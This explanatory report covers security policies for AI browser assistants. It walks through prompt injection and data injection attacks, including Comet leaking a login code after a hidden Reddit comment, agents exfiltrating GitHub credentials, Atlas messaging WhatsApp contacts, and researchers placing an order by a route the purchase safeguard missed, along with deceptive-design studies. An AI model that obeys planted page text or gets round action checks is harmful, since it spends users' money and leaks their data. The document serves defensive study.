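# Conservative action policies for AI assistants that browse the web

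## How a browser assistant reads pages and acts

A browser assistant is an AI system that reads web pages and clicks, types and navigates for a user. Examples include Claude in Chrome from Anthropic, ChatGPT Atlas from OpenAI, Comet from Perplexity and Gemini in Chrome from Google. People use them to fill in forms, compare products, book travel and buy things, often in a browser that is already logged in to their email, bank and shops. The assistant reads text that strangers wrote and acts through the user's accounts. A conservative action policy limits what the assistant may do without further checks when strangers' text may have influenced it. Whether such a policy's benefits outweigh its drawbacks depends on how the assistant works.

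### The loop

A language model proposes actions, and the software around it, called the harness, shows it pages and carries out or refuses each action. In the assistant that *WebFovea* (2026) describes, every effect on a page passes through a single function in the harness. At each step, the harness gives the model the user's task, the kinds of action it may take, a text record of its earlier thoughts and actions, the five latest screenshots and, where it helps, one sentence about what the last action did. The model returns brief reasoning and one action. The harness performs the action, captures the page again and repeats the process. The loop ends when the task is done, or when the assistant can make no progress or decides to stop.

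*Who Pays the Price?* (2026) writes this down compactly. Let x be the user's request, o an observation of a page and a an action. By step t the model has the history

h_t = {x, o_1, a_1, …, o_t}

and it picks its next action from that history: a_t = A(h_t). Everything the assistant has read since the task began is therefore an input to what it does next, including pages it left ten clicks ago. Nor does it start with a finished plan. As *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (2026) points out, later actions stay undetermined until the page content arrives. That is why the assistant can cope with a site it has never met, and also why a page has so much leverage over it.

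Assistants are no longer limited to one action per round. OpenAI's developer guide to computer use now recommends that its GPT-6 Astra model write a short script, which the harness runs in an isolated environment. One script can combine several actions with loops and conditions, so a harness that used to inspect a single click now has to inspect a small program.

The page can also change during the several seconds the model may need to choose an action. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Atomicity for Agents*, give the example of the Forbes homepage, where an advert loads late and covers the spot the assistant had chosen, so the click opens the advert. They tested ten open-source assistants on pages that changed in this way and found the weakness across them. Their remedy is to compare the page with the earlier observation just before acting, which cuts the time in which a change can go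 unnoticed from seconds to roughly a hundred milliseconds. Any check on an action, whether by software or a person, has the same problem, because the page can change after the check and before the action.

### Three views of one page

The harness gives the model a web page in one of three forms, or a mixture of them. The first is the DOM, the tree of elements from which a browser builds the page, passed as HTML text. The second is the accessibility tree, a shorter outline that browsers produce for screen readers, which lists headings, links, buttons and their labels. The third is a screenshot. In both text forms, the harness attaches an identifier to each element, and to click an element, the model gives its identifier. If the model has only a screenshot, it has to give coordinates instead.

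*TimeWarp* (2026) shows an old Wikipedia homepage as HTML, an accessibility tree, and a screenshot. The HTML is mostly tags and attributes, the accessibility tree reduces each link to one short line, and only the screenshot shows how the page looks.

The choice matters a good deal for how well the assistant works. Enomoto, Obara and colleagues (2026), in *Read More, Think More*, ran 330 office tasks, such as ordering items and filtering lists, with different views and models. Three of the models show the pattern:

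| View | Input per step (tokens, measured with GPT-5.1) | GPT-5.1, high reasoning effort | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | gpt-oss-20b, high reasoning effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accessibility tree | 6,720 | 55.8% of tasks | 52.4% | 46.4% |
| HTML | 56,653 | 73.3% | 67.0% | 27.6% |
| Accessibility tree and screenshot | 7,446 | 59.7% | 53.6% | cannot take images |

Stronger models did better with the long version of the page, while the small open model did much worse, partly because it named elements that did not exist. Those models are no longer the newest. But if capable models do better when they read more of the page, developers have a reason to show them more of it, including text written by strangers, which can be a security risk.

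Products combine different views of a page. According to Anthropic's *Get started with Claude in Chrome*, the extension needs one browser permission to read page text and another to click, type and take screenshots. OpenAI's *Publishers and Developers* asks site owners to label buttons and forms properly for screen readers, because Atlas uses the same labels to work out what each element does.

No view of a page exactly matches what a person would see. Iqbal (2026), in *What It Is, Not What It Says*, notes that a hidden form field does not appear in the accessibility tree, but the browser still submits it with the rest of the form. Text that a page hides from human visitors can also reach the model.

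### Who wrote the page

Suppose a user asks her assistant to buy earbuds for under £80 at a shop where she is logged in. The product page contains the shop's own text (the product name, the price and the "add to basket" button), customer reviews, an advert, and her saved payment card. One of the reviews is malicious and is aimed at AI assistants rather than human shoppers.

Villa and Tan (2026), in *Prismata*, use a very similar case, in which a shopper's assistant encounters a planted review while ordering a bow tie. They sort the contents of such a page by author: the site's developers, its users, sellers whose listings the site hosts, and outside parties such as advertisers. Iqbal cites measurements that found outside parties' content on 92% of pages, and a median of 66 such parties per site among the thousand most popular sites. Many of these parties load content from others, so about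 half of websites show content that they did not load themselves.

Untrusted content is anything on a page that neither the user nor a site operator the user trusts can vouch for. On the earbuds page, that means the reviews and the advert. *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) defines it in nearly the same way, as content the page's owner cannot vouch for, regardless of where it came from. A listing that the shop pulled in from an outside supplier would count as untrusted. The definition assumes the shop is honest, and on a site the user has no reason to trust, all the content is untrusted, including the price.

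Browsers separate websites by origin, which is the scheme, host and port of a web address. The same-origin policy stops a script from one origin reading data that belongs to another, and all three parts must match exactly for two origins to count as the same. *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a page at http://www.example.com, whose port is 80 by default. A script loses access if the scheme changes to https, the "www." is dropped, or the port changes to 8080. This rule prevents an advert running in its own frame from reading the user's saved card on a shop's page, and prevents the shop from reading the user's email in another tab.

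The assistant can carry data from one origin to another without breaking the rule, because no script crosses between them. It reads the email, keeps the text in its history, then goes to the shop and enters data from the email there. Sending the user's private data to someone not entitled to it is called exfiltration. Wang and colleagues observe that an assistant can do this by accident, for instance by summarising everything visible on a page that embeds another site and posting the summary there.

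Origins also don't reliably show who wrote the content. Customer reviews come from the shop's own server, so they carry the shop's origin. Anything a third party's script writes directly into the shop's page carries that origin too. Iqbal found that, on 1,270 real pages, the browser's standard records attributed 58.7% of third-party elements to the site itself.

### One stream of text

In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into an ordinary form field and a careless program runs them. Developers fixed this with parameterised queries, which keep the command and the user's input separate so that the database never interprets the input as a command. David C argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, that language models have no such separation. A model takes a sequence of tokens (words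 and pieces of words) and predicts the next one. The user's request, a shop's product description and a stranger's review all arrive in that same sequence. Developers can mark the page as data or train the model to prefer the user's words, and both help, but neither changes the underlying mechanism, which does not distinguish instructions from data.

A model does not necessarily obey whatever it reads. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that most of the attacks OpenAI knows of against ChatGPT fail because the model refuses. But this does not guarantee that the next attack will fail. Cleaning the input does not guarantee it either. Sites already strip executable code out of reviews, but a hostile review can be plain English, which passes through unchanged.

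Indirect prompt injection is text or images that an attacker places in content the assistant will read, to make it follow the attacker's instructions. The idea goes back to *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023), which showed that attackers could control an application built on a language model by planting prompts where it would later retrieve them. In the earbuds case, an attacker might write a review to make the assistant post the user's address in a public reply.

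In data injection, an attacker plants false information, without any instructions, that the assistant relies on when it chooses an action. In the hostile review, the attacker might falsely claim that the shop has replaced the £60 pair with a £79 pair. The assistant then follows the user's request and stays within her budget, but buys the wrong pair. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses the term more narrowly, for attacker's text that passes for data the model has reason to trust, such as the sender of an email or the identifier of a button. In both senses, the assistant still pursues the user's task but relies on false information from the attacker.

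Data injection is harder to rule out in principle, because reviews are supposed to influence a purchase. Villa and Tan treat fake reviews as a moderation problem that predates assistants and that platforms should handle. That is partly fair, but an assistant now both reads the reviews and decides whether to pay, which shoppers used to do themselves.

### The confused deputy

Security engineers use the term "confused deputy" for a program that someone tricks into using its authority on their behalf. The term comes from Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which tells a "nearly true story" about a compiler at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. The operators gave the compiler permission to write files in its own directory so that it could record usage statistics. The company's billing records were in the same directory. Users could also name a file for debugging output,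 and one of them named the billing file. The operating system let the compiler open that file because the compiler had permission to write there, and the billing information was lost.

Each piece of software had worked as intended. Hardy argued that the compiler held authority from two sources, its operators and the user who ran it, and had no way to specify which one it was using for a given write. He favoured using capabilities, which are tokens that both identify a file and grant permission to use it. The compiler would write debugging output only through a token that the user supplied, and a user with no right to the billing file would have had no token for it.

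The browser assistant is in the same position as the compiler, because it can spend the user's money and read her messages, while the person who wrote the hostile review cannot. David C thinks the assistant's problem is worse, since programmers can repair a classical confused deputy, whereas a language model is "inherently confusable". When the model proposes an action, there is no reliable record of whose words led to it. Some of the later designs are meant to rebuild that record outside the model.

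### Sources and sinks

OpenAI looks for risks using what it calls source-sink analysis. An attacker needs both a source, which is a way to influence the system, and a sink, which is a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context. A hostile review is a source, but if the assistant can only read, the harm is limited to something like a bad summary. A purchase button is a sink, but it does no harm if no text from a stranger could have influenced the decision to press it.

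On the earbuds page, the sources are the reviews and the advert. The sinks are what the logged-in assistant can do from there: pay with the saved card, reply to a review, change the delivery address, or open a link that sends data out in its URL. Most of these are consequential actions, meaning actions that use the authority of the user's account, such as buying, sending, deleting or changing settings. OpenAI's developer guide counts even typing sensitive information into a form as transmitting it, so a rule that checks only when the assistant clicks "submit" is too late. The type of action is also of little use to the harness. Villa and Tan point out that the same click command might complete a purchase, answer a reviewer or open an advert, depending on which element the identifier refers to.

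Under this analysis, designers can either keep untrusted content away from the model or restrict the actions it can trigger after reading that content. OpenAI compares the second approach to a customer service desk. A company that runs such a desk expects some callers to deceive its staff, so it caps the refunds each employee can give.

### What makes a policy conservative

A filter acts when it recognises an attack. OpenAI is pessimistic that filters can recognise well-developed attacks, because this amounts to detecting a lie, often without the context needed to expose it. A conservative action policy instead applies whenever untrusted content may have influenced the assistant, even if nothing looks suspicious, so an honest five-star review triggers the same restrictions as one containing an attack.

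How much it restricts depends on its design. David C relays a strict version from an exchange between the developers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. Under it, when a model processes information from some party, its privileges drop to that party's level. Applied literally, this rule would stop the assistant from buying the earbuds once it had read the reviews, because reviews can come from any customer, and customers may not spend each other's money. A milder rule would let it read the reviews, compare prices and fill the basket, but require it to ask before paying.

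The first drawback of such rules is that the assistant may finish fewer tasks. Researchers measure this with the task completion rate, the share of legitimate tasks the assistant finishes. Villa and Tan's defence, which hides some content and disables controls the task does not need, lowered that rate from 29.9% to 26.6% when no attack was present. Iqbal's defence, which shows the model one element at a time, disrupted 3.7% of tasks. These figures come from different tasks and measures, so they don't show which design is better. They do suggest that selective restrictions can disrupt fairly few tasks, although Villa and Tan's baseline is weak because their assistant failed about seven tasks in ten even without the defence.

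Interruptions are the other drawback. Iqbal remarks that asking about every step would defeat the purpose of having an assistant. Parker (2025) says in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* that Google's assistant pauses before purchases, payments and messages, and that Google expects to keep adjusting its limits on which sites the assistant may use, to reduce needless friction. Claude in Chrome's side panel starts in a mode in which Claude works continuously and stops only when it judges that something needs approval. Designers can often trade one drawback for the other. An assistant that refuses to pay leaves the earbuds in the basket, whereas one that asks first can buy them, provided the user is at the keyboard and reads the question.

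## Instructions planted in web pages

How much interruption a user should accept depends on what strangers can make her assistant do and how often they try. A planted instruction works only if it reaches the model and the model acts on it.

### Where the instructions sit

Attackers can most easily plant instructions where the public can post, such as in reviews on the earbuds page, or in forum comments, job listings and marketplace offers on other sites. They need no control over the site to do this. Adverts work the same way, except that the attacker pays for the space. An attacker who runs a whole site controls every word on it, but first has to bring assistants there, for instance with a link on social media.

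Much planted text is invisible to people. It may sit in a part of the page's code that browsers never display, or the page's styling may make it too small or faint to notice. Whether it reaches the model depends on the view the harness supplies. HTML includes text that never appears on screen, while a screenshot shows only what the browser draws. Even so, Chaikin and Sahib reported in *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots* (October 2025) that Comet and other browsers could pick up instructions from screenshots in which a person would see none. Images can also redirect an assistant without using words. In *Adversarial Images Hijack Web Agents from Visual Grounding to Browser Execution*, Han, Li and colleagues (2026) used altered pictures to redirect assistants' clicks in 91.9% of tasks on average, although they had full access to a model when preparing the pictures.

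A user watching the page won't notice instructions in hidden text, because nothing on the page looks wrong. Instructions in a visible review are harder to filter out. A harness could discard hidden text and lose little useful information, but if it discards reviews, the assistant can no longer use them to choose earbuds.

### From crude overrides to social engineering

Early planted instructions were direct orders. OpenAI gives the example of someone editing a Wikipedia article to include orders to any AI system that visits the page. Models whose training had not included such orders often obeyed them. Newer models are better at ignoring them, so attackers now give the model reasons to comply. In March 2026 OpenAI wrote that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, which manipulates people with a believable story.

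In 2025, outside researchers reported an attack email that looked like an ordinary follow-up about a company restructuring. Along with routine items, it contained a request for the assistant to find an employee's name and address and submit them to an outside system, falsely described as part of the company's compliance process. The user had asked ChatGPT to do deep research on the day's emails and check every source that might bear on the new employee process. With the user's request worded this way, the attack worked in 50% of tests.

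That figure covers one email and one very permissive user request, so it is not a general success rate for attacks on ChatGPT. The attack also came through an inbox instead of a web page. But the example shows why a believable task is hard to refuse. The user had asked the assistant to follow up on whatever it found, so the planted task looked like part of the job.

Web pages offer plenty of similar cover. A shop may really require a customer to confirm her address before it takes payment, and a booking site may really send her to another page to verify her email. An assistant that ignored every instruction on a page could not get through a checkout. It has to decide which instructions belong to the task, and the attacker can write one that seems to. (Sometimes the attacker needs no instruction at all, because a false fact is enough.)

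### Diverting an assistant in the middle of a task

Many attacks in earlier research tried to replace the user's task with the attacker's. Users tend to notice such attacks because they never get what they asked for. In *WebTrap*, Liu, Pan and colleagues (2026) aimed for a less conspicuous attack, in which the assistant leaves the user's task, carries out the attacker's, then returns to finish the user's.

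WebTrap exploits the assistant's willingness to do whatever the task seems to require, using planted text that presents the attacker's errand as a necessary step in the user's task. The text can occupy up to three pages, so the attack can build gradually as the assistant moves through the site. The attacker knows the layout of the pages on the user's route but not the exact task, and cannot write to the protected area where the harm takes place.

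Liu and colleagues tested this by extending two existing sets of attack scenarios into longer tasks, in which the assistant moves from page to page collecting information to answer a question. Their main target was DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus, an open-weight model. The table gives results for tasks based on GitLab, a site that hosts software projects. The attack success rate is the share of single attempts in which the assistant completed the attacker's entire goal.

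| Task length | WebTrap success | Best earlier attack | User's task completed under WebTrap | User's task completed with no attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 66.7% | 58.3% | 75.0% | 95.8% |
| Medium | 58.3% | 25.0% | 41.7% | 91.7% |
| Short | 50.0% | 29.2% | 91.7% | 100% |

The best earlier attack assumed that the attacker knew the user's task, an advantage WebTrap lacked. When Liu and colleagues allowed three attempts at each long scenario, WebTrap's success rate rose to 91.7% of scenarios. In a separate set of file-browsing tasks, it succeeded in 25% of single attempts, while none of the earlier attacks reached the full goal.

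The evidence only partly supports the claim that the attack is stealthy. In the long web tasks, including some based on Reddit, the assistant completed both the user's goal and the attacker's in 47.6% of runs, compared with 17.5% for the best earlier attack. In the medium tasks that share was 23.8%, and many users would have noticed that their task had failed. Diverted runs also took longer, averaging 16.6 steps compared with 9.9 for unaffected runs. A harness could conceivably monitor for the extra steps.

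Liu and colleagues suggest that long tasks make assistants easier to divert because an assistant tends to continue in the direction it has already taken. In their tests, this tendency grew with depth. They also argue that the assistant's judgement declines, but the evidence for this is mixed. Deeper into a task, the model got worse at recognising a correct path but better at recognising a wrong one.

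They then tried several defences on the long GitLab tasks. Three reminded the model of its task or told it to disregard outside instructions. These cut the attack's full success rate to between 12.5% and 29.2% of single attempts, but the attack still influenced the assistant at some point in more than 90% of runs. The strictest defence checked each page piece by piece and removed whatever looked like an attack. It reduced the attack's success rate to 4.2%, but completion of the user's task also fell, from 75.0% to 58.3%.

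Liu and colleagues conclude that such defences reduce attacks only by severely sacrificing usability. That is fair for the file tasks, since the assistant could not finish any of them under the strict filter. It seems too strong for the web tasks, where the filter stopped nearly every attack and made about one more task in six fail. The samples are also small (the GitLab percentages are consistent with 24 cases per length), and the researchers simplified the harmful operations so that an assistant would not look safe merely because it lacked the skill to carry them out. WebTrap is good evidence that an assistant can complete both the attacker's task and the user's in one run, but weaker evidence of how often this would happen to a current product on a real site.

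### From one page to an action on another site

Because the assistant can carry text between sites without breaking the same-origin policy, an instruction on one site can lead to an action on another. The model proposes opening a second site, and the harness opens it in the user's browser. The browser attaches the cookies that keep the user logged in, so the second site treats the visit as hers. The assistant can then read her data or act for her there. If the attacker wants the data, the assistant must also put it somewhere the attacker can read, such as a public comment thread.

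Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026) compares such attacks to two old web security problems: cross-site scripting, in which an attacker's code runs inside a page the user trusts, and cross-site request forgery, in which a hostile site makes a logged-in browser send a request to a different site. Developers spent years building defences against both. Trail of Bits, a security company that carried out attacks of this kind on several browser assistants, attributes the attacks to inadequate isolation, because the assistant works in the same browser and with the same accounts as the user.

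In August 2025, Brave published the best-known early case, which involved Perplexity's Comet browser. Brave makes a competing browser and was developing its own assistant. *Agentic Browser Security* (Chaikin and Sahib) describes a user who opened a Reddit post and asked Comet to summarise it. One of the comments contained a hidden instruction. With no further input from the user, Comet found the email address on her Perplexity account, read a one-time login code in her open Gmail, and posted both in a reply to the comment. The attacker could then take over her Perplexity account. Summarising the post did not require Comet to read her email or post anything.

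Brave reported the problem on 25 July 2025, and Perplexity made a first fix within two days. Brave retested a day later and found the fix incomplete. By 13 August the problem appeared to be solved. After publishing the case on 20 August, however, Brave found that Perplexity still had not fully fixed this kind of attack, and reported it again. Brave's recommendations included requiring the user's approval for sensitive actions and keeping assistant browsing separate from ordinary browsing. Sahib says in *Prompt injections in agentic browsers* that OpenAI built several of these recommendations into Atlas.

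In June 2026, the security firm LayerX tested a hostile web page on six products: ChatGPT Atlas, Comet, Anthropic's Claude extension, Fellou, Genspark and Sigma. All six copied login credentials from the user's account on GitHub, a site for software projects, and sent them to the attacker (Mascellino, 2026, *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials*). None flagged this as a violation of its rules. The stolen file was a harmless stand-in. The test shows that the attack could work on each product, but not how often it would succeed over many attempts.

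According to LayerX, OpenAI fixed the problem, Anthropic attempted a fix that failed, and Perplexity closed the report without acting. The makers of Fellou, Genspark and Sigma did not reply. According to The Next Web's *“BioShocking” tricks AI browsers into leaking your passwords*, LayerX contacted the vendors between October 2025 and January 2026, so the versions it tested are older than the June date suggests.

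Gulf News' *Browser AI flaws let hidden prompts blast spam to all your WhatsApp contacts* describes an attack on Atlas that the firm Zenity demonstrated at the Black Hat security conference in Las Vegas in August 2026. A user asked Atlas to sign up for a newsletter through a link on X. The linked page contained instructions for the assistant, and Atlas opened the user's logged-in WhatsApp account and messaged every contact, inviting them to sign up too. The attack could therefore spread from one person's contacts to the next. WhatsApp itself had no flaw, and its encryption was intact.

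In a second experiment, Atlas added a delivery address and put a tablet in the basket of a signed-in Amazon account. OpenAI's safeguards stopped Atlas from completing the purchase, but the researchers got the order placed by another route. A conservative action policy that blocks one way of buying something may therefore leave others open.

Zenity reported more than 20 problems in products from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and Perplexity, and considered Atlas the best protected of those it tested. According to CTech, Zenity also showed that attackers could go through Comet, Gemini and Microsoft's Edge to reach developer tools on the user's computer and potentially take control of it.

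OpenAI received the findings in January 2026. It says that it strengthened Atlas earlier in the year and that the same protections now cover browsing in its newer ChatGPT app. It had already decided to discontinue Atlas on 9 August and replace it with a Chrome extension and browsing in its desktop app. After an earlier Zenity disclosure, which SiliconANGLE (2026) covered in March, Perplexity fixed the underlying fault, tightened its confirmation rules for sensitive actions, and let company administrators turn the assistant off on chosen sites. The password manager 1Password added options to disable automatic sign-in and to ask before it fills in credentials.

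LayerX and Zenity have a commercial interest in alarming results, but OpenAI and Perplexity changed their products in response to their findings, which suggests that the problems were real. Zenity's co-founder Michael Bargury told CTech, "This is not a bug we can patch away." The repeated repairs to Comet and the failed repair to Claude's extension fit that view. Conservative action policies such as confirmation rules and site blocks should stay useful longer than a fix for a single attack.

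### What researchers find on live websites

Researchers wrote the instructions in all three cases. Several groups have searched the public web for instructions planted by other people, and most of what they found is much cruder.

Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, made the most detailed count of planted instructions. They searched about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for nearly 4,000 phrases typical of such instructions. This sample contained 1.2 billion addresses. They added results from two services that scan internet servers, and reviewed the matches to remove tutorials and news articles about the subject. This left 15,387 instructions on 11,722 pages. Within Common Crawl, about one page in 124,000 contained a planted instruction, and the affected pages belonged to 285 of 24.8 million hosts.

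They sorted the instructions by apparent purpose, and some instructions fell under more than one heading:

| Apparent purpose | Instructions |
|---|---|
| Disrupting the AI system, mostly by making it produce nonsense | 8,894 |
| Protecting personal information or copyright | 4,093 |
| Exposing visitors that are AI systems | 3,096 |
| Overriding the model's task for no clear reason | 2,632 |
| Promoting a product, site or person | 1,521 |
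| Extracting secrets | 13 |

Many of the people who wrote these instructions were defending their sites against AI companies' data collectors or playing jokes on them. Site operators wrote about 80% of the instructions, and only 1.4% came from users' comments and similar posts. Malicious user posts like the earbuds review are therefore rare in this sample. But Common Crawl contains little from social media or from pages behind logins, where strangers post a lot of content.

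The total also overstates what reaches a browser assistant. About half the instructions were in HTTP headers, which a server sends with a page but which do not appear in the DOM, the accessibility tree or a screenshot. Khodayari and colleagues confirmed only 236 instructions that a human visitor could see. However, the instructions tend to last. Of the affected pages with an archived copy from a year earlier, 65.8% already had an instruction in that copy.

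To test whether the instructions worked, Khodayari and colleagues asked 13 models to summarize pages containing 100 of them, using four versions of each original page, for 5,200 runs in all. Models followed the planted instruction in 3.9% of runs on plain text and 1.1% of runs on HTML. Small models reached 8% on plain text, while closed models such as GPT complied in 0.6% of runs overall. Models probably complied most often on plain text because it removes the signs that a passage was hidden. The HTML figure somewhat understates the risk, since a fifth of the HTML runs ended in errors, largely because the page was too long. In six runs, the model identified the instruction as malicious and followed it anyway.

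These failure rates are for summarization tasks, with no logged-in accounts and nothing to buy or send. They show that most instructions now planted in web pages are weak, but they do not measure how often an assistant would take a harmful action.

Google reached a similar conclusion in April 2026 from its own search of Common Crawl. Most of the instructions it found were pranks, guidance for AI summaries, or attempts to promote a business or keep AI systems away. It also found a small number of attempts to steal data, none of them advanced, and some destructive commands that it thought unlikely to work. Detections in the malicious category rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google didn't publish the underlying counts, so the increase may be only a few pages.

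The security company Palo Alto Networks found more serious attempts. *Fooling AI Agents*, a March 2026 report by its research team, Unit 42, describes live pages that tried to make AI systems buy running shoes, take out a subscription, donate money or send $5,000 to the attacker. One scam advert carried 24 planted instructions meant to get it past an AI system that reviews adverts. Unit 42 knows of no confirmed success against such a reviewer. The most common aim in its data, at 28.6%, was still to make the system produce irrelevant output. Forcepoint's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* adds ten verified cases from live sites, including attempts to commit financial fraud and steal the keys that programs use to log in to online services.

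None of these searches can show how far attackers have shifted to social engineering. Khodayari and colleagues classed 99% of the instructions they found as direct attempts to replace the model's task, but they had searched for phrases typical of such attempts. Unit 42 classed 85.2% of its cases as social engineering, but its definition includes crude claims of special authority. Google and Forcepoint also started by searching for familiar phrases. Any search of this kind could miss a planted message as ordinary as the restructuring email in OpenAI's example.

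## False facts and deceptive page design

Data injection and much deceptive page design contain no instructions, so searching for suspicious phrases or training a model to ignore commands doesn't protect against them. For example, a seller may post fake reviews, or a shop may add a warranty to the basket and leave the customer to remove it. Sellers and site designers used most of these methods on people long before browser assistants existed.

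### A false rating on the earbuds

Suppose the user asks for the best earbuds under £80, and the assistant narrows the choice to two pairs, one at £60 and one at £79. Both have 4.3 stars and are otherwise alike, so the £60 pair is the better buy. But the £79 pair has only 60 reviews, so ten false five-star reviews would raise its average to 4.4. Those reviews need not contain any instructions to the assistant, and the £79 pair is still within budget.

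Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, measured how much such a difference matters. They built a mock shop that showed eight products in two rows of four, and asked assistants to pick one that would suit a typical person. The products came from Amazon listings in eight categories, including staplers and washing machines. For each category, they generated 500 arrangements, randomly changing positions, prices, ratings, review counts and labels such as "Sponsored". This let them separate each feature's effect from the product's underlying appeal.

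They then fitted a standard model of choice, in which each product j has a score U_j and the assistant picks it with probability

P(j) = exp(U_j) / Σ_k exp(U_k)

where the sum runs over all the products on offer. For GPT-4.1, the score rises by 8.3 for each extra star and falls by 1.612 for each unit of the natural logarithm of the price. The £79 earbuds therefore lose 1.612 × ln(79/60), or about 0.44, because of their price. With equal ratings, the formula gives them a 39% chance against the £60 pair. The false tenth of a star adds 0.83 to their score, and their chance rises to about 60%. For Claude Sonnet 4, the same calculation gives a rise from 39% to 51%. Earbuds were not among the products tested, and an assistant on a real site could read more than a results page, so these figures are only illustrative. They do show how a small false fact can reverse the likelier purchase.

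### Badges, positions and wording

Other features of the page had effects at least as large. For a product that the assistant initially picks 10% of the time, the table shows how often it picks the product after a single change. The figures for position come from applying the formula above to the estimates of Allouah and colleagues.

| Change | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
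| "Sponsored" label added | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| Rating raised by 0.1 | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |
| "Overall Pick" badge added | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| Moved from bottom row to top row | 27.4% | 24.0% | 13.5% |

All three models were less likely to choose a product labeled as sponsored. But sellers pay for sponsorship largely to get a better position, and moving to the top row raises a product's chance of being chosen far more than the label lowers it. A seller whose listing ranks highly in the search results can therefore win sales from assistants without making any false statement.

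The "Overall Pick" badge comes from the shop, so the models had some reason to value it. But a dishonest seller can add a fake badge to a product photo. *Who Pays the Price?* describes a test that added an invented bestseller badge to the photo of a pack of Diet Pepsi without changing the text or ratings. A defence that checks only the page's text would miss the fake badge.

Allouah and colleagues also asked a second AI model to rewrite one product description in each category to appeal to the assistant, without inventing features. In three-quarters of cases the new wording made no significant difference, but in one case it raised a phone cover's share of Gemini's purchases by 23.6 percentage points. These descriptions were meant to be truthful, so even detecting every false claim would not remove this kind of influence.

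Instructions reduced some biases more than others. Telling the assistant to ignore position made little difference, and the position bias remained when the researchers replaced the page with a plain list of product data. Also telling it to prioritize price made it more sensitive to price and reduced the badge's effect on its choices. The models made mistakes even without manipulation. When eight listings were identical except that one had a rating 0.1 higher, Claude Sonnet 4 failed to choose it in 28.7% of trials. The researchers did not run the same tests on people, so the results don't show whether human shoppers would do better.

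### Loud claims and early offers

Newer models seem less swayed by blatant marketing. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) simulated a market in which assistants acting for customers exchanged messages with assistants acting for restaurants and building contractors. In their descriptions, some businesses claimed false awards, invented thousands of happy customers, or warned of food poisoning at competitors. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected, and GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly resisted. GPT-4o and two small open-weight models sent more money to the businesses that lied.

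Many of the false claims were in capital letters and read like bad advertising. An assistant that discounts them might still accept a rating of 4.4 because it looks plausible.

All the models in the simulation also favored the first offer they received, accepting it between 60% and 100% of the time and rarely choosing the third. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model that best resisted false claims, took the first offer every time in some conditions. A business could therefore gain more by replying quickly than by offering a better product. The simulated assistants were messaging each other, so the size of the effect may differ for an assistant reading web pages, but one that stops at the first acceptable option would also leave a false claim unchecked.

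### Designs meant to mislead people

Deceptive designs, often called dark patterns, steer people into choices they would not otherwise make. Common examples are a pre-ticked box for an extra service, a countdown that creates false urgency, and a button label that uses a double negative to disguise what the button does. *Investigating the Impact of Dark Patterns on LLM-Based Web Agents* (Ersoy, Lee and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 review by the US Federal Trade Commission and consumer protection networks abroad, which found at least one possible dark pattern on nearly 76% of the sites and apps it examined. An assistant is therefore far more likely to encounter a deceptive design than a planted instruction.

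*DECEPTICON* (Cuvin, Zhu and Yang, 2025) tested assistants on 600 tasks with generated websites and 100 with saved copies of real ones. In each task, the assistant could avoid the deceptive design and still complete what the user wanted. On the generated sites, the design succeeded in 59.6% to 78.5% of attempts, depending on the assistant. It succeeded in 31% of attempts by a group of 200 people whom the researchers had not warned. The assistants completed nearly every task when the deceptive elements were removed, so general incompetence does not explain the gap.

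One assistant had to choose between two air fryers that both cost $882.90. It chose the one advertised as reduced from $1,669.99, reasoning that the discount made it better value, although the advertised earlier price was no evidence of quality.

Cuvin and colleagues conclude that more capable models are more vulnerable to deceptive designs. The designs succeeded 38.5% of the time against the smallest version of Qwen-2.5-VL and 73.7% of the time against the largest. However, the smallest version completed only 11.7% of tasks, so in at least about half its attempts it neither did what the user wanted nor fell for the design. Weak models probably avoided some of the designs only because they didn't get far enough to be deceived. More reasoning made OpenAI's o3 neither more nor less vulnerable.

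Guo, Wolfe and colleagues (2025) found much less difference between assistants and people in *SusBench*. They used a browser extension to insert deceptive designs into 55 live shopping and service websites, then gave 313 tasks to five assistants and samples of those tasks to 29 people. Of the 29 people, 25 thought the designs belonged to the sites. The table gives the share of encounters in which assistants and people avoided the design, overall and for five of the nine types tested.

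| Type of design | People | Browser Use with GPT-5 | OpenAI's assistant | Anthropic's assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All nine types | 67.5% | 68.3% | 63.7% | 62.4% |
| Hidden fees or other information | 17.6% | 8.6% | 14.7% | 9.4% |
| Pre-selected options | 44.1% | 36.7% | 24.1% | 18.8% |
| Confusing wording | 46.7% | 42.9% | 44.1% | 34.1% |
| Disguised adverts | 60.0% | 69.0% | 83.9% | 83.9% |
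| Pop-up adverts | 86.2% | 100% | 65.5% | 65.5% |

The differences between people and assistants on any single type were too small to be statistically reliable. The pattern for adverts may still reflect what each assistant could see. Browser Use, an open-source assistant, received the page's elements as well as a screenshot, which helped it find faint close buttons. The assistants from OpenAI and Anthropic received only screenshots, but these showed the small word "Advertisement" above a fake button, a label that Browser Use's outline of the button sometimes left out.

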